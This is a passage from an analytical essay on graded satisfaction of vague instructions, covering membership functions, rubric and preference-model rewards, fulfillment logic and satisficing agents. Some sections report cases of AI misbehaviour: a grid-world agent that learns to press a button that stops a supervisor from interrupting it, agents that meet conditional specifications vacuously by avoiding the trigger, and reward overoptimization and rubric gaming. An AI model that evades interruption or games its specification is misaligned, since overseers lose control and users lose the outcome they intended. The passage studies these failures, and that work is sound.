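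An agent that relies on votes doesn't need a rule for combining judgments of "small" and "red". It can show people a ball and ask whether it is a small red ball, and their answers will already reflect any effect the whole description has on how they read its parts. But it would need a new poll for every new instruction, and it would learn how acceptable the ball is to people in general, while the speaker might be in the minority.

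### Verities from distances between concepts

Decock and Douven derive Edgington's verities from relations between concepts. They build on a suggestion by the linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee that a thing's degree of membership in a category is the proportion of ways of drawing the category's boundary that include it.

On Kamp and Partee's account, a borderline case's degree depends on which ways of drawing the boundary we count. If we count every way of sorting the borderline cases, each case gets degree 0.5, because every way that includes it can be paired with one that differs only in leaving it out. For "tall", we can rule out any boundary that includes one person but excludes someone taller. Hampton objects that "fruit" has no such obvious ordering. He argues that to rank tomatoes above pumpkins, Kamp and Partee would have to bring back the similarity to a prototype that they wanted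 to do without.

Decock and Douven's framework builds in similarity by representing concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness. The distance between two things in the space represents how different they are. A shade belongs to the colour whose prototype is nearest. Several shades are equally good examples of red, so there are many ways to choose one prototype for each colour. Each choice produces a slightly different set of sharp boundaries. The verity of "this ball is red" can then be the proportion of choices on which the ball is nearer to the red prototype than to any other.

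Suppose that hue runs along a line, with the best reds between 0 and 10 and the best oranges between 30 and 40. If we choose one prototype from each range and put the boundary halfway between them, the boundary can be anywhere from 15 to 25. A ball with a hue of 15 or less is red whichever prototypes we choose. If we weight all the choices equally, a ball at 18 is red to degree 0.82 and a ball at 20 to degree 0.5. In this simple case, the resulting curve is exactly the one in Hampton's sample formula, with *H* at 15 and *L* at 25.

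Since the numbers are proportions, they obey the laws of probability, as Edgington assumed verities do. The account also makes her theory easier to test. We can find the prototypes by asking people for the best examples, and the distances by asking them to judge similarity, and then see whether the verities predict how often people say "red".

The exact figure still depends on where the best examples end, and "one of the best reds" is itself vague. If the best reds extend to 12 instead of 10, the ball at 18 is red to degree 0.85 instead of 0.82. The method also suits colours better than sizes. There are best examples of red, but Hampton points out that for words such as "tall" there can always be a more extreme case. It isn't obvious which diameters should count as prototypes of "small", unless the other balls in the room suggest some.

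## What do graded rewards for AI systems measure?

AI developers already train models to raise numbers that look like degrees of satisfaction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a number called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever earned high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a common version for language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

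Doubling every reward or adding 0.1 to each doesn't change training under this method, but squaring the rewards does. If three answers get 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the middle one is exactly average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Squaring gives 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81, with an average of about 0.52, so training now discourages the middle answer even though the order is the same. The distances between rewards therefore matter, as they did when an agent averaged degrees under uncertainty.

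A reward that is always either 1 for success or 0 for failure has no intermediate scores that could be spaced incorrectly. A soft reward target also allows scores between 0 and 1, so it needs a method for assigning them. Suppose a speaker asks a model for "a short, friendly invitation to a picnic", and the model writes a 90-word invitation. Six common methods could each give it a score of 0.7.

| Source of the score | Why the invitation gets 0.7 | What the number measures |
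|---|---|---|
| Averaged human labels | 7 of 10 people say it is short and friendly | Share of raters |
| Preference model | The model predicts that 70 per cent of people would prefer it to a stock invitation | Strength of preference |
| Grade from a model | A language model gives it 7 out of 10 | A rating |
| Probability of "yes" from a model | Asked whether it is short and friendly, a language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 | Confidence |
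| Checklist | It meets 7 of 10 items but lacks the date, the address and a deadline for replies | Fraction of items met |
| Formal specification | The limit is 300 words, and it leaves 70 per cent of them unused | Distance from a boundary |

### Raters, comparisons and graders

Averaging people's answers is the simplest method. If *y*ᵢ is 1 when rater *i* says yes and 0 when they say no, the score for *n* raters is (*y*₁ + … + *y*ₙ)/*n*. Machine-learning researchers call this a soft label. To treat it as a degree of satisfaction, we would have to assume that raters disagree only because "short" and "friendly" have many acceptable standards, and that the share of raters using each standard matches the weight it should get. If three of ten raters said no because they had skimmed the invitation, the resulting 0.3 drop in the score is noise.

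Yu and colleagues have several AI models grade each item 0, 0.5 or 1, and use the median grade as the label for training a new grader. For grades of 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the average is 0.67. The median of an odd number of grades depends only on their order, so changing the numbers on the scale doesn't change which grade is the median, as long as the order stays the same. However, if every grader has to say yes or no, the median is the majority verdict, and a 70–30 split in favour of yes becomes a 1.

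A preference model starts from comparisons. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, summarize the usual procedure: people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on its scores. The standard formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is:

Probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

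Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. A lead of about 0.85 gives a probability of 0.7. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions, so no particular score means "wholly satisfied". We can get a number between 0 and 1 for a single answer only by comparing it with a reference, and the number depends on which reference we choose. If the stock invitation were better and its score rose by 1, the number for the speaker's invitation would drop from 0.7 to 0.46, even though that invitation had not changed.

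For such a number to be a degree of satisfaction, people would have to prefer one answer to another only because it fitted the instruction better. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. But even if people compared answers only by how well they fitted the instruction, the number would be wrong in simple cases. Two invitations that are both perfectly short and friendly would each have an even chance of being preferred to the other, and so would two that are equally long and rude.

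*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer gains 2 points for each clear win and 1 for each narrow win, loses 2 for each clear defeat and 1 for each narrow defeat, and gets nothing for a tie. Eight invitations of equal quality therefore get 0 each, whether they are all good or all bad. This does no harm in training, which subtracts the group's average anyway, but the speaker can't learn from the reward how well any of the invitations did.

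A model can also grade answers one at a time. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model grade answers from 1 to 10 and rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. The formula (*g* − 1)/9 turns a grade *g* of 7 into 0.67, while dividing by ten gives 0.7. For the results to be degrees of satisfaction, the steps between grades would have to be equal, and a 10 would have to mean that the answer fully satisfies the instruction, not that it is the best answer imaginable. People's ratings don't meet the second condition, since people rate some odd numbers above others even though all are equally odd, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model's ratings to meet it.

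Many systems use the grader's confidence instead. In Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, the score for a checklist item is:

log (probability of "yes") − log (probability of "no")

A probability of 0.7 gives a score of 0.85. A grader might be unsure because the invitation is borderline, the question is confusing, or the grader is bad at counting words. Its confidence could equal the degree of satisfaction only if it had all the relevant facts and divided its confidence in proportion to the acceptable standards.

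Fan and colleagues found that the gap between graders' scores for satisfied and unsatisfied answers is much larger on some items than on others. On one set of data, the gap averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 between items. Items with larger gaps count for more in an equally weighted sum. To correct for this, Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale each item so that unsatisfied answers averaged 0 and satisfied ones averaged 1. The share of groups that the grader ranked entirely correctly then fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, and on a second set of data from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent.

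One reason not to widen a small gap between scores is that doing so also magnifies the errors around it. Leaving the gap small makes sense if the scores measure confidence, because when a grader barely distinguishes satisfied from unsatisfied answers on an item, its scores for that item should count for less. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how much any one item could contribute.

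*MetaRubric* (2026) instructs its grader to score some of these things separately. For each item, the grader gives three numbers from 0 to 1: whether the answer correctly fulfils the requirement, whether the required content is there at all, and how well the evidence supports it. The first is the closest to a degree of satisfaction, but it is still a model's rating, and the instructions don't guarantee that it measures satisfaction alone.

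### When is a checklist score a degree?

A checklist, or rubric, splits a request into items that a grader can check one by one. Gunjal and colleagues calculate the reward as:

(*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ)/(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents a weighted sum as the general form of rubric-based rewards. Each item scores 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and that score is multiplied by the item's weight. One weighting scheme gives essential items a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings about pitfalls 0.9. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the basic reward is the fraction of required items that the answer meets, and developers can add bonus items and penalties.

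The picnic invitation gets 0.7 because it lacks a date, an address and a deadline. All three are clearly missing, so the score reflects incomplete work rather than a borderline case. The model has done 70 per cent of the job, like the agent that brought seven red balls instead of ten, but a guest may find an invitation without an address useless.

A checklist could measure a degree of satisfaction if its items were different ways of making the same vague request precise. For "short", the items might be "under 50 words", "under 60 words" and so on up to "under 140 words". The 90-word invitation meets the last five of these ten items, so it scores 0.5. With suitable weights, this is the kind of degree that Iacona and Iaquinto define. Real checklists consist of separate requirements, all of which the speaker wants met, so the fraction of items met doesn't measure the degree to which a single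 vague request is satisfied.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticize the sum for another reason. Two answers that meet different items can get the same total, and fixed weights don't reflect how well each item separates better answers from worse ones. They instead borrow a method from educational testing that describes each exam question by its difficulty and by how well it separates strong students from weak ones. They treat the items an answer meets as evidence about a single hidden quality. This is reasonable when all the items reflect the same quality, but it estimates something like an underlying quantity, so we would still need a membership function to determine how much of that quality counts as satisfying the speaker.

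### Distance from a boundary

Engineers often write requirements in a formal language in which every statement has a precise boundary. Signal temporal logic, one such language for behaviour over time, also gives each statement a number for the margin by which a system meets or misses it. For "the speed *x* always stays below *c*", the number is the smallest value of *c* − *x* at any moment. It is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. When "and" joins two statements, the combined statement gets the lower of their two numbers.

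These margins come in units such as metres per second, so someone has to rescale them to get a score between 0 and 1, and combining a speed with a distance requires a common scale. But even a rescaled margin isn't a degree of truth. The invitation fully satisfies the 300-word limit, and its score of 0.7 only measures how far below the limit it is, so a blank page would score 1.

With some care, a designer can turn a margin into a degree of truth. The playroom's membership function for "small" gives (15 − *d*)/10 to balls between 5 and 15 centimetres, which is a ball's distance from the 15-centimetre boundary divided by 10. This represents a degree because "small" no longer applies at all at 15 centimetres, and because the function stops rising at 5 centimetres, where the word clearly applies. The designer has to find these two points by looking at how people use the word, since the formal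 language doesn't specify them.

The phrase "satisfied to a degree" also appears in an older paper with yet another meaning. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, studied affordances, the actions that a situation makes possible. They define an action's intent as the distribution of outcomes that the action should produce. An action satisfies its intent to degree ε if:

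distance between the intended and actual distributions ≤ ε

Suppose a robot intends to move one square to the left, but the action fails a tenth of the time and leaves the robot where it was. The distance between the intended and actual distributions of outcomes is 0.1, so the action satisfies the intent to degree 0.1 and to every higher degree. Any action satisfies any intent to degree 1. This degree, ε, is a permitted error, so an agent that maximized it would be allowing more error, not satisfying the intent better. Khetarpal and colleagues use ε to set an upper limit on how much a robot can lose by planning as if its actions always worked as intended, and a smaller ε gives a tighter limit. Their graphs plot 1 − ε, which rises as the requirement becomes stricter.

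Editing the invitation can change its six scores in different ways. For example, adding a six-word address raises the checklist score to 0.8 and lowers the score for distance from the word limit to 0.68, but may not change the share of people who find the invitation short and friendly.

### Fulfillment Priority Logic

*Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) describes a language in which designers can state what they want a robot to do. Its rewards are designed around partial satisfaction from the start. The basic notion is fulfillment, a number from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete fulfillment) for how fully the robot meets an objective. The designer chooses the function that produces this number and has to check that it matches the intention.

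The robot gets a fulfillment value for each objective at every step. Before combining the objectives, the system estimates each one's average future fulfillment, giving later steps less weight. A robot that is perfectly upright 70 per cent of the time can therefore get the same score as one that always leans a little and is upright to degree 0.7.

To combine two objectives with "and", the logic uses a power mean:

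((*f*₁^*p* + *f*₂^*p*)/2)^(1/*p*)

The designer sets *p* to zero or less. At zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the square root of *f*₁ × *f*₂. As *p* falls, the result approaches the smaller of *f*₁ and *f*₂. El Mabsout and colleagues use 0 or −1 in their experiments.

They contrast this with fuzzy logic, where the product rule turns 0.7 "and" 0.7 into 0.49 even if both halves are the same objective. Fulfillment stays at 0.7, as it would under the minimum. A more important difference is that the playroom's crimson ball is small and red to degree 0.7 under any t-norm, but the geometric mean gives it 0.84. So the geometric mean, like the average, yields an overall score rather than a degree of truth.

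The gap widens as the list of objectives grows. If a robot completely fulfils nine objectives and fulfils a tenth to degree 0.1, the geometric mean of all ten is 0.79. El Mabsout and colleagues prove that a given combined score guarantees a minimum score on each objective. With two objectives and *p* at −2, a combined score of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.83 on each by their formula, although their text gives 0.38. With ten objectives and the geometric mean, the guarantee falls to 0.35. An objective fulfilled to degree 0 always brings the combined score to 0, so a scarlet beach ball still fails.

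Designers set priorities by raising the minimum score for less urgent objectives. A positive offset δ replaces *f* with (*f* + δ)/(1 + δ). For a simulated moon lander, El Mabsout and colleagues gave fuel efficiency an offset of 0.5, so a lander that wastes all its fuel still scores 1/3 on that objective. The lander first learns to approach the landing pad, then to touch down properly, and then to save fuel.

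El Mabsout and colleagues reject weighted sums partly because of how people choose the weights. They cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning experts relied on trial and error. They also think that a sum can reward a robot for giving up on one of its objectives, and they give an example in which two objectives compete for effort. If the robot puts efforts *b*₁ and *b*₂ into the objectives, it fulfills them to degrees *b*₁(1 − α*b*₂) and *b*₂(1 − α*b*₁), where α sets how strongly they compete.

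| Efforts, with α = 1 | Fulfillments | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average favours complete success on one objective and complete failure on the other, which fits "or" better than "and". The geometric mean favours the even split, which seems closer to what a speaker who asked for both wanted, although she may have no use for two things that are each a quarter done.

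In the experiments, simulated robots learned quickly with the new method. The moon lander reached the target score after 20,000 steps of practice, compared with 36,000 for CrossQ, the strongest rival, and 128,000 for the older algorithm the method builds on. Hopper, a one-legged robot, needed 27,400 steps, compared with 66,600 for CrossQ and 154,400 for the older algorithm. The target scores use each task's standard rewards, which are weighted sums, so the new method did better even by the measure it was meant to replace. The new algorithm also differed from the others in other ways, but when El Mabsout and colleagues removed only the logic, Hopper's standard score after 48,000 steps fell from 2,289 to 750.

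Without the logic, Hopper often learned to stand still, which earned about 1,000 points under the standard reward. Standing still scored only 0.000038 for fulfillment, because the designers' formula required every limb to move forward. The logic helped, but so did the designers' decision to make movement an objective the robot couldn't skip. However, after long training, the method performed worse than other algorithms, and errors in estimating fulfillment can lead the robot to work on the wrong objective.

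Designers probably don't always treat fulfillment as a measurement. To make a pendulum's angle matter more than the force used to hold it up, El Mabsout and colleagues squared the fulfillment for the angle, so that 0.7 became 0.49. If 0.7 was the degree to which the pendulum was upright, the squared value no longer measures that degree. They report that the pendulum still ends up upright without the squaring, but more slowly. In this case, the number is partly a way to control how fast the system learns.

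### Adding weighted scores

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IACM-RL*, took the approach that El Mabsout and colleagues reject. They trained an assistant that operates apps for people who change their minds, for example by asking for an alarm at 07:00 and then moving it to 06:30. The reward is:

1.0 × (tracking what the user wants) + 1.0 × (behaving sensibly) + 0.5 × (outcome) + penalties for malformed answers

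Each part is a sum. Choosing the right tools and types of argument earns up to 2.5 points, while reverting to an outdated value loses 0.5 and inventing a value loses 0.8. Completing a whole chain of dependent steps earns 4 points for outcome, completing at least 80 per cent earns 2.5, and completing at least half earns 1. The system then limits the total to between −4 and 8.

Rescaling that range so that 4.4 points became 0.7 would not make any claim about the user's intention true to degree 0.7. After the weighting, a completed chain earns 2 points, which offsets four returns to outdated values. A user who finds the alarm back at 07:00 is unlikely to weigh successes against errors in this way. The outcome score also more than doubles when the assistant completes 80 per cent of a chain instead of 79, though the user may not care about that difference at all.

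The trained assistant averaged 64.0 across several tests, compared with 61.2 before this training and 62.6 for the best rival method. Most of the gain depended on two additional training objectives, since the average fell to 61.5 when Zhu and colleagues removed them and kept the reward. They didn't compare the weighted sum with another rule for combining scores, so these results don't show that weighted sums are a good way to do it.

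*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler formula for an assistant that offers help without being asked. It subtracts λ times the burden of intruding from the value of the help, where λ sets how much intrusion matters. The result measures whether the help justifies the interruption, so a mediocre suggestion that bothers nobody could score higher than an excellent one made in the middle of a meeting.

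### Sums, vetoes and all-or-nothing rewards

Several groups have trained models on the same checklists but with different rules for combining the item scores into a reward. Researchers at Meta (He et al.) compared three rewards for training the language model Llama 4 Maverick. The first is 1 if an answer meets every item and 0 otherwise. The second is the fraction of items met, and the third is the average of the first two. The table gives the percentage of test answers that met every item.

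| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier in a conversation | System instructions | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of items | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The model averaged 51.4 before this training. The all-or-nothing reward came first overall, but the test was also scored all-or-nothing, which gave that reward an advantage. The fraction-of-items reward did clearly better on instructions from earlier in a conversation. The mixed reward's three results average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, so it may have come last.

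Huang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They trained three models and tested them on six benchmarks, most of which measure the general quality of an answer. The largest model averaged 65.5 and 66.4 when trained with two weighted sums, 61.4 with a reward that included a veto for breaking hard rules, and 61.3 with a reward based on the lowest item score. Both weighted sums also beat the other two rewards on the two smaller models, by about 3 to 5 points.

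The paper's own method did best, scoring up to 68.9 on the largest model. It keeps the weighted sum but shifts weight during training towards the items the model is still weak on. This may be a good way to train the model, but the same invitation could get a higher reward in the first week than in the second, even though it is equally friendly in both.

Plain sums did badly on medical questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares rewards for a small model, Qwen3-4B, using two measures. "Coverage" is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. A language model graded both.

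| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same items in groups, where every item in a group must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall grade based on the same items | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with rules for automatic failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Under the weighted sum, the model could make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. Changing only the combination rule recovered about a third of the loss. Partial credit for each group and a single overall grade worked about as well as requiring every item, so strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. None of the rewards returned appropriateness to its starting level. The effect also varied by subject. Under the weighted sum, a similar measure fell by 11.2 points in science but rose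 by 16.0 in writing.

Gunjal and colleagues also found that a single grade from a model that could see the checklist worked best overall, and that fixed weights could be brittle. In one of their medical tests, this method scored 35.9 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for a grader without a checklist. The single grade works well in both papers, but it is the hardest score to interpret because nobody has stated how the grader combines the checklist items.

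According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most systems still use a weighted sum, but several recent ones modify or replace it. *V-Rubrics* (2026) gives weighted partial credit but withdraws it if the answer falls into a named pitfall. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains models to design molecules, uses the geometric mean so that a model can't sacrifice one property to perfect another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) feeds the item scores into a probability model that accounts for how items depend on one another, then calculates an expected value. In that system, a score of 0.7 means a 0.7 probability that the item holds, so there is no obvious way to represent an item that is certainly half satisfied.

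Yu and colleagues first stretch the item scores within each group of answers to magnify small differences. They then add up the weighted scores, but set the reward to 0 if the answer fails an essential item or only partly satisfies two of them. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and an answer gets 0.92 on each of two essential items. If every answer in the group got 0.92 on both, the system counts both items as fully satisfied. If another answer got 0.97 on each and none got less than 0.92, both of the 0.92s become 0.5, and the reward is 0. On three sets of training data, the complete system did 0.8 to 1.7 points better than a reward that checks only the final answer. The stretched score may help the model learn, but it depends as much on the other answers in the group as on the answer being scored.

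A reward rule can also fit the speaker's intention and still be a poor way to train a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a version that puts every item into a single group, so that an answer must satisfy all of them. In about two thirds of cases, all the answers to a question got the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from them. If every invitation the model writes lacks something, an all-or-nothing reward gives each of them 0. The speaker might well throw them all away, but the model would not learn which one came closest.

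## Is the action with the highest degree what the speaker asked for?

An agent that knows the exact degree to which each ball in the playroom fits the words "small red ball" still needs a rule for choosing one. It could bring the ball with the highest degree, the first ball it finds with a degree of at least 0.6, or a random one of the best three. Agents that agree about every degree can therefore bring different balls if they use different rules.

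If satisfaction is all-or-nothing and some action satisfies the instruction, then "do something that satisfies it" and "do something that satisfies it to the highest degree" allow exactly the same actions. Once there are degrees in between, the two rules can allow different actions, and the all-or-nothing theory gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

### "A small red ball" and "the smallest, reddest ball"

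Some instructions include a rule for choosing. Suppose the room holds three crimson balls, 2, 4 and 8 centimetres across. The table gives the degree to which bringing each ball satisfies each instruction.

| Instruction | 2 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring the smallest ball" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Bring a small ball" | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| "Bring a ball that fits 'small' as well as any ball here" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

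If somebody takes away the two smaller balls, the figures for the 8-centimetre ball in the first and last rows rise to 1. Its figure for "Bring a small ball" stays at 0.7, unless the change of context also shifts what counts as small. So how well a ball satisfies "Bring a small ball" depends on its own size, not on how it compares with the others. An agent that always brings the ball with the highest degree treats "Bring a small ball" as if it were the instruction in the last row.

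A speaker who says "Bring the smallest, reddest ball" makes the comparison explicit but may be asking for a ball that doesn't exist. In the original playroom, the smallest candidate was the orange-red ball and the reddest was the crimson one. She presumably wants the best compromise, so the agent has to weigh size against colour. If she asks for "a small red ball" instead and the agent finds a crimson one of 4 centimetres, it can stop looking because it has nothing to weigh.

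### For and against the best fit

The case for maximizing starts with the speaker's complaint when the agent brings the 8-centimetre crimson ball although a 5-centimetre one of the same colour was lying beside it. She says, "There was a small one right there", and nothing in her request justifies the agent's choice. As far as the request goes, a ball that fits better is never a worse choice. This principle depends only on the order of the degrees, and it also covers the case in which no ball fits fully.

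I find no flaw in the principle itself, one might say, but it establishes less than a maximizer needs.

 It shows that the best-fitting ball is a right answer, not that every other ball is a wrong one.

The words "as far as the request goes" also leave out a lot. Suppose a crimson ball of 5.2 centimetres, small to degree 0.98, is at the agent's feet, and another of 5 centimetres is at the bottom of the toy chest, under a sleeping cat. A maximizer will move the cat to get the smaller ball. The speaker wanted a ball that was small enough, and she would rather have had it ten minutes earlier. A defender of maximizing can reply that she also wanted the ball quickly, so speed should be one of the conditions. But she also wanted dry paint, a quiet room and a ball that no other child was holding. Until somebody adds a condition for one of these, the agent gives it no weight and will sacrifice any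 amount of it for a gain of 0.01 in smallness.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives a reinforcement learning example of a missing condition. An agent in a small grid world had to reach a goal and could press a button that stopped a supervisor from interrupting it. When the reward depended only on the original task, the agent learned to press the button in 47 of 50 training runs. When the reward also required leaving the button alone, the agent never pressed it and met both conditions half the time, the most the environment allowed.

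An agent with a modest target might have pressed the button too, since aiming lower doesn't supply the missing condition. It does leave room for other considerations. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents whose goal is a set of acceptable results, such as buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most €1 each. The agent gains nothing by haggling the price down to 60 cents. Many plans meet the goal, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as how cautious they are. But the agent is guaranteed to meet the goal only on average. A plan with an even chance of buying no fruit or twenty pieces also averages ten, so the other criteria have to exclude it.

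### Stopping at a threshold

Aiming for "enough" is usually called satisficing, an idea that *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes from the economist Herbert Simon. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives a standard definition, in which an agent explores until it finds an action whose value is above a set level, then sticks with that action. In the paper's simplest model, the agent acts at random while no known action is good enough. Acting at random makes sense for an agent that is still exploring, but in the playroom it could mean bringing a beach ball because the best ball had degree 0.7 and the level was 0.75. A sensible satisficer therefore needs a second rule for when no ball is above the level, and the obvious one is to bring the ball with the highest degree.

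A threshold also brings back the sharp line that degrees were supposed to remove. If the agent accepts any ball that is small to degree 0.7 or more, it accepts one of 8.00 centimetres and rejects one of 8.01. The sorites paradox then returns, with "small enough" in place of "small". If size is the only condition, the membership function is also unnecessary, because the rule "at most 8 centimetres" would accept the same balls.

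A satisficer can answer that the line is a feature of the agent's behaviour, not of the meaning of "small". The agent has to take or leave each ball, and it can leave one of 8.01 centimetres without holding that the ball isn't small. This seems right, but it doesn't support degrees of truth, because someone who rejects them can give the same answer and have the agent pick one acceptable cut-off.

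*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* proposes that a language model should maximize one quality, such as helpfulness, and keep others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. To find a threshold, the researchers had a model answer test prompts and scored the answers for harmlessness with a reward model, on a scale from −36 to 0. They divided the scale into six equal bands and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. It judged over 90 per cent of those that scored −12 or more to be harmless, so −12 could serve as the threshold. The paper describes this choice as not particularly difficult in practice, but the threshold came from GPT-4's yes-or-no judgments and a decision that 90 per cent was enough, not from the scores themselves. Each band was also six points wide, so the test couldn't show that −12 was a better threshold than −10.

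How much a threshold restrains an agent depends on where the threshold is set. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) notes that a satisficer becomes a maximizer if its threshold lies between the values of the best and second-best options. Giving each extra gain less value than the last doesn't restrain the agent. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the agent would still try to maximize the remaining gains, so further gains might have to lower the total value once the agent has enough.

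A flat-topped membership function, under which a ball of 3 centimetres counts as small to the same degree as one of 5, doesn't fully avoid this problem if the agent maximizes the expected degree. The agent is never completely sure of its measurements, so it could measure every ball a hundred times to find the one most likely to be under 5 centimetres, even though each round of measuring might raise the expected degree by only a millionth.

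### "If the guest is cold, warm the room"

With conditional instructions, the agent may be able to reach degree 1 without doing what the speaker had in mind. Suppose a guest has just come in from the snow. "The guest is cold" is true to degree 0.8 and "the room is warm" to degree 0.3. Under Łukasiewicz's rule, "if the guest is cold, the room is warm" has degree min(1, 1 − 0.8 + 0.3), or 0.5. The agent can raise this by heating the room. It can also give the guest a blanket, which lowers the degree of "the guest is cold" to 0.3 and raises the degree of the conditional to 1 without warming the room.

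The table compares the blanket with heating the room, under the four rules for "if" from the sorites paradox. Here *x* is the degree of "the guest is cold" and *y* is the degree of "the room is warm". Heating the room brings *y* to 0.7 while *x* is still 0.8.

| Degree of "if" when *y* is less than *x* | Nothing done | Room heated | Blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *x* + *y* (Łukasiewicz) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
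| *y*/*x* | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1 |
| *y* | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Larger of 1 − *x* and *y* (used in all cases) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Changing the t-norm doesn't help, since the first three rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives from t-norms, all assign degree 1 to the blanket. Even the rule in the last row gives the blanket the same degree as the heating.

The guest may welcome a blanket, but the agent could also make the guest leave, so that no guest in the house is cold. Whether avoiding the condition is acceptable depends on the instruction. If a speaker says, "If you spill the paint, mop it up", it is best not to spill any. If she says, "If the alarm rings, leave the building", disconnecting the alarm would be a terrible thing to do. The two instructions have the same logical form, so the conditional's degree of truth doesn't show whether avoiding the condition is acceptable.

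The problem also arises in two-valued logic, and Bacchiani looked for it in trained agents in an audit published in September 2026. In one grid world, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and if it ever entered a square marked "act", it had to visit a square marked "reset" later. One eight-move path goes through both squares and another avoids "act" altogether, yet both satisfy the whole specification. Bacchiani distinguishes them by checking whether a successful path would still have satisfied the specification if "reset" had been impossible to reach. If so, the path's success did not depend on visiting "reset". An agent's vacuity score is the share of its successful paths for which this is true.

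Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards and compared each agent's vacuity score with the average for others that had done equally well. Agents rewarded only at the end, for satisfying the whole specification, scored 0.24 higher on average. Agents also rewarded for progress towards satisfying it scored 0.17 lower. Agents trained on the task alone showed no clear difference. In a simulated taxi, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have obliged it to visit a maintenance point, so it satisfied the maintenance clause without ever carrying it out.

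Exact scores were possible because these environments are tiny. Avoiding a maintenance warning may be good driving, but a perfect record of satisfaction is not evidence that the taxi would go for maintenance if the warning came on. Bacchiani recommends tests that force the agent into that situation.

One repair for the guest's case is to fix *x* at its value before the agent acts. The agent then has to make the room warm to degree 0.8, and neither the blanket nor the door helps. But it also has to keep heating the room after the guest has warmed up or gone home. Edgington's conditional verity suggests another repair. If the standards for "cold" and "warm" are unrelated, the verity of "the room is warm" given that the guest is cold is 0.3, with or without the blanket, so only heating the room raises it. If the guest isn't cold at all, the conditional verity is undefined, which fits the idea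 that the instruction doesn't apply in that case.

### What happens when agents maximize an estimate

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the true degrees. A real agent estimates them, and the action with the highest estimate is often one whose degree it has overestimated. Flat-topped functions make this worse. If forty thermostat settings are all warm to degree 1, only estimation error determines which of them gets the highest estimate and is chosen.

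Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Human judgments were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model's answers against a small model's scores and checked them against the large one. In one method, the language model wrote *n* answers and the small model picked the one it scored highest, with *n* as high as 60,000. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. For this method, it followed the formula:

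True score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

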